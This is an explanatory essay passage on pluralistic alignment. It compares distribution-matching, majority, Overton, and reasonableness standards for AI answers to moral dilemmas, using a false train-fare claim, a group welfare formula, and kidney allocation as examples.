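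The best way to handle the single-reply problem is to tell the user how people divide. For example, the model could say that about 85 in 100 people would keep quiet and ask the friend to repay the money, while 15 would report it, and then explain each group's reasons. Every user then hears the minority view, and nobody's advice depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend something similar to prevent *false balance*, which is presenting a fringe view as if it had as much support as a common one.

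This approach requires the model to forecast the split accurately, and models are often wrong about contested scenarios. The model should also specify whose opinions the figures describe. Some users may take "85 in 100" as grounds for following the majority, so it may be better to give the reasons before the numbers. If the model has no reliable figures, it can still describe both views.

Developers can train a model to present several views in one reply. Modular pluralism needs several models to do this, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it alone.

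OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies are also closer to Overton pluralism than to random draws. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should present balanced perspectives on contested political and social questions instead of arguing for one side, according to an analysis in Lawfare. But a false train fare is not really a political controversy, and a user who asks about it may reasonably want a recommendation.

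### Judging reasonableness instead of verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues argue against using human verdicts as the standard for most moral questions. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference answer, such as one from crowd workers or experts. Only ten checked whether a verdict was within acceptable moral bounds rather than whether it matched a particular answer. Twenty-eight measured consistency, 13 tested whether users could steer the model's moral outlook, and three tested whether the model could tell when it needed more information.

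They argue that we don't expect other people in a diverse society to share our views, only to be reasonable, and that we should ask the same of models. By their account, a reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- gives adequate reasons for them;
- treats morally similar cases alike;
- makes understandable mistakes.

The main benefit is that other people can predict how such an agent will respond to moral reasons, which makes it easier to trust and cooperate with.

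This standard gives very different results from the measures based on human answers. In the train fare case, a model that always recommends reporting disagrees with the majority and is 85 points away from the human shares, but it could pass all four of Snoswell and colleagues' tests if it gave good reasons. A model that matches the human shares perfectly by randomly varying its answers would fail the third test, because it treats identical cases differently.

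The second test is hard to apply because a model can write a convincing justification that had nothing to do with its verdict. None of the 69 papers checked whether this happened. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' related worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tries to assess more than a model's verdicts by testing five skills separately. A model has to find the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgment, and notice what information is missing.

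Reasonableness is a better standard than popularity for a model's own advice, but it leaves two problems. First, someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. The human distribution can help, since an answer that 15 percent of careful people give deserves consideration, but the share alone can't show that the answer is reasonable. Second, a model that passes all four tests could still give every user the same side of a contested question, which is the worry behind the third premise. To address this, Snoswell and colleagues would let users and communities steer the model within reasonable limits.

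### Which target suits which use?

| Use | Target | In the train fare case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a survey | The full distribution | 85 percent keep quiet, 15 percent report |
| Advising one person | Reasonable options and the user's own values | Explain both options, and recommend one if asked |
| Choosing one action for a group | A decision rule the group accepts | Keep quiet, if the rule is a simple majority |
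| Acting where rights or settled facts are at stake | The right or the fact | The trip didn't take place, however people vote |

A model's answers should match the human distribution when the model is used to predict survey results or stand in for respondents. A model that always gave the majority answer would leave out the other answers people give.

When a model advises one person, it can combine Overton and steerable pluralism by explaining both options and asking what matters most to the user. If the user wants a single recommendation, the model can give one and mention that a sizeable minority would disagree. There should be limits on how far the model adapts to the user's values, because they may include prejudice.

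The model's answers also don't show whether it has adopted the user's perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that, in one field, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's.

**Choosing for a group.** Everyone in the group has to live with the same action, so the case for following the majority answer is much stronger. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose a company has 100 employees and must choose between two rules for small false claims. Under rule A, 85 employees would rate their situation 6 out of 10 and 15 would rate it 1. Under rule B, everyone would rate it 5, so rule A wins the vote 85–15.

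Sorensen and colleagues suggest comparing such options with a formula that can give more weight to the people who are worst off:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's rating, and α sets how much inequality counts against an option. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and rule A wins by 5.25 to 5. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and rule B wins by 5 to about 4.6. At very high values of α only the lowest rating matters, and B wins by 5 to 1. Choosing α is a moral decision, so the group should make it rather than the model.

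Proportional choice makes more sense when the same group decides repeatedly. If 15 of 100 colleagues always want one restaurant and the rest want another, it seems fair to go to the first for about 15 lunches in 100, so that everyone gets a turn. Users who each ask for advice once don't share the results in this way.

Neither the distribution of human answers nor the majority view should determine a model's answers about settled facts or rights. If 15 percent of people wrongly believe that the friend took the trip, a model that matched the distribution would mislead 15 users in 100. If 85 percent of people would rather give a kidney to a patient of their own ethnicity, it would be unacceptable to choose the patient by following the majority or by drawing an answer at random from the distribution.

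Some decisions about who gets a donated kidney are dilemmas, such as whether to favour the patient who has waited longer or the one who would gain more years of life. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. It argues that a model which a hospital consults repeatedly should match the distribution of human judgments and make moral uncertainty visible.

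These two goals can conflict. If the model draws its recommendation at random, the doctors see one confident answer and can't tell that people are divided. It would be safer for the model to report the disagreement and leave the choice to the people responsible, who can apply a published rule or hold a lottery between patients with equal claims.
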